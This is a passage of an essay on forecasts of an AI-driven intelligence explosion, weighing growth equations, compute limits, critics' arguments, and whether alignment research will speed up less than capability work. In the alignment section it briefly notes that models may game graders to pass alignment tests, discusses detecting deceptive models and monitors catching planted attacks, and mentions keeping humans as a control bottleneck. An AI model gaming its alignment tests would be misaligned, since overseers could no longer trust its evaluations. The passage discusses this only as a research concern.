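*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the originals but mostly failed to pick better questions. Bodkin's assumption would predict this gap, which appeared in a field with no connection to AI research. But most human political scientists would also fail to improve on that scholar's questions. And a gap measured at one date doesn't show how fast it is closing.

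A comparison of two models in TasteVal somewhat supports the faster rate. When Jaffe and Sherburn let the models see their scores, Claude Opus 5.0 used computing 8 times as efficiently as the older Opus 4.5. Both models did worse when the scores were hidden, but Opus 5.0 was still about 9 times as efficient, so the ability to work without a visible score had improved just as quickly. With only four tasks, this could be chance. The models could also still guess at a fixed score, whereas real value has no such score and people may disagree about it.

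AI performance on METR's judgement tasks also improved over the past year, from clearly inadequate evaluation designs to borderline ones. I therefore expect the true rate to be above Bodkin's 0.5, but the evidence for a rate as high as 3 comes from skills that can be scored.

### Computing power for experiments

AI labour can't replace the computing power that experiments need, just as it can't replace judgement. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour with the same compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. In the growth equation, fixed compute then has the same effect as human judgement with w at 0.5, so r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate.

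Better judgement partly makes up for the shortage of compute, because it gets more out of the same chips. The reorganised routine of trying everything saves the researcher's time by using more compute, so the company needs judgement again once compute is scarce.

The square-root rule probably overstates the speed-up from very large increases in AI labour. It implies that a million times the labour would make research a thousand times as fast on the same chips. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way" whether progress will keep accelerating with fixed compute.

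Both takeoff models avoid the problem for the near future by assuming that compute keeps growing. Bodkin's model assumes growth of about 180 percent a year, regardless of how research is going. That seems reasonable for two years, barring a market crash, but it means part of the forecast takeoff comes from an AI company's spending. A takeoff date of 2029 is also more exposed to a shortage of money, chips or electricity than a date of 2027.

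*CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, a set of course notes, models what happens if smarter AI helps expand the supply of compute. Intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I^α · C^(1−α), where C is compute, and C grows at a rate proportional to I^c. If c is below 1, compute lags behind and self-improvement "fizzles" into polynomial growth, which can still be fast. If α and c are both one half, intelligence grows as the sixth power of time, so it increases 64-fold between the first year and the second, but by only 77 percent between the tenth and the eleventh.

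### Naam's case against an explosion

In late September, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps improve AI, and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. On the simplest reading of his figure, each gain in capability now leads to another a fifth to a tenth as large. If the fraction is a fifth, the gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, which levels off at 1.25 times the original gain.

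OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Progress has required exponentially more compute and money, and better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. Naam has also seen no acceleration so far.

METR's assessment, which appeared less than six weeks later, counts strongly against the last point but not against the others. The current strength of the loop also doesn't show how strong it will become. When an AI system does only a small part of the research, only a small part of its improvement carries over into further progress, so the same gain in capability should have a larger effect as AI takes over more of the work. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could overturn the estimate.

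The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion after the assessment. According to Smith's (2026) summary of their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth equation, that means β is above zero, which almost everyone accepts. An explosion depends on whether λ is larger than β, and AI labour that gets cheaper every year could offset the rising cost of ideas.

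Naam's chart of the loop uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists that includes Tom Cunningham of METR. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* turns the model into a game that lets players change its assumptions. So economists on both sides of the argument use much the same equations and disagree mainly about what numbers to put in them.

Diminishing returns could also be far steeper than these equations allow. A post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares designing intelligent machines to playing chess, where additional computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches only about T log T after time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. That would refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion must "unquestionably" follow. But the post presents this only as plausible,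 and a doubling of Anthropic's pace is hard to reconcile with it.

Lambert expects difficulties with coordination. As a company applies more agents and compute to a problem, the agents repeat more of each other's work and more is lost in coordinating them, which corresponds to a low λ in the equation. A company could give its agents different instructions to keep them from converging, but somebody would have to decide which directions were worth a team of agents. Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

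Smith is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts it matters as much as people think, because AI may become superhuman in most respects by 2040 either way. But whether that takes two years or fourteen matters a great deal to anyone trying to make AI safe.

### Alignment research may speed up less

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If less of it is checkable than of capability research, AI will speed it up less. Suppose 80 percent of capability research is checkable and 40 percent of alignment research is, and AI makes the checkable part of both ten times faster. In one calendar year, capability researchers would then do 3.6 years' work at the old pace, and alignment researchers would do 1.6 years' work. These shares are invented, but the gap in accumulated work would grow every year as long as capability research had the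 larger checkable share.

There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Baig and colleagues note that much safety work forecasts the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can test the forecasts. To detect whether a model is deceptive, a researcher has to establish what it believes and intends, which is contested even when the model is available to study. Errors in capability research usually lead to bad scores, but a model may score well despite an error in alignment research, because a model that works out what its graders reward will also try to pass alignment tests, as Højmark and colleagues warn.

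Some alignment research is easy to measure, though, such as the project on weaker models supervising stronger ones, in which Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers. Researchers can also count how many planted attacks a monitoring system catches, or how often a model breaks a rule. Cheap trials help here too, because a team can test hundreds of training methods for side effects it once had no time to look for. But the supervision result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and a monitor that catches every planted attack may still miss kinds of attack that researchers didn't think to test.

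Slow progress in judgement also delays dangerous capabilities. If Bodkin is right about validity, alignment researchers have until 2029 rather than 2027, and will have better AI tools in the meantime. A company could also assign staff freed from coding by AI to the parts of alignment that need human judgement. Growth equations can't predict whether it will, because that is a budget decision.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck as a way to keep control, because people have a chance to notice problems whenever they must step in. Companies or governments could preserve the bottleneck deliberately. Bodkin's model includes a version of this, in which researchers do extra work because the rules require people to understand the results and take responsibility for them.

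Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes companies can build powerful AI safely and opposes a general pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that researchers, even with AI speeding up their work, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. By that estimate, the 20 months between Bodkin's two dates would not be nearly enough.
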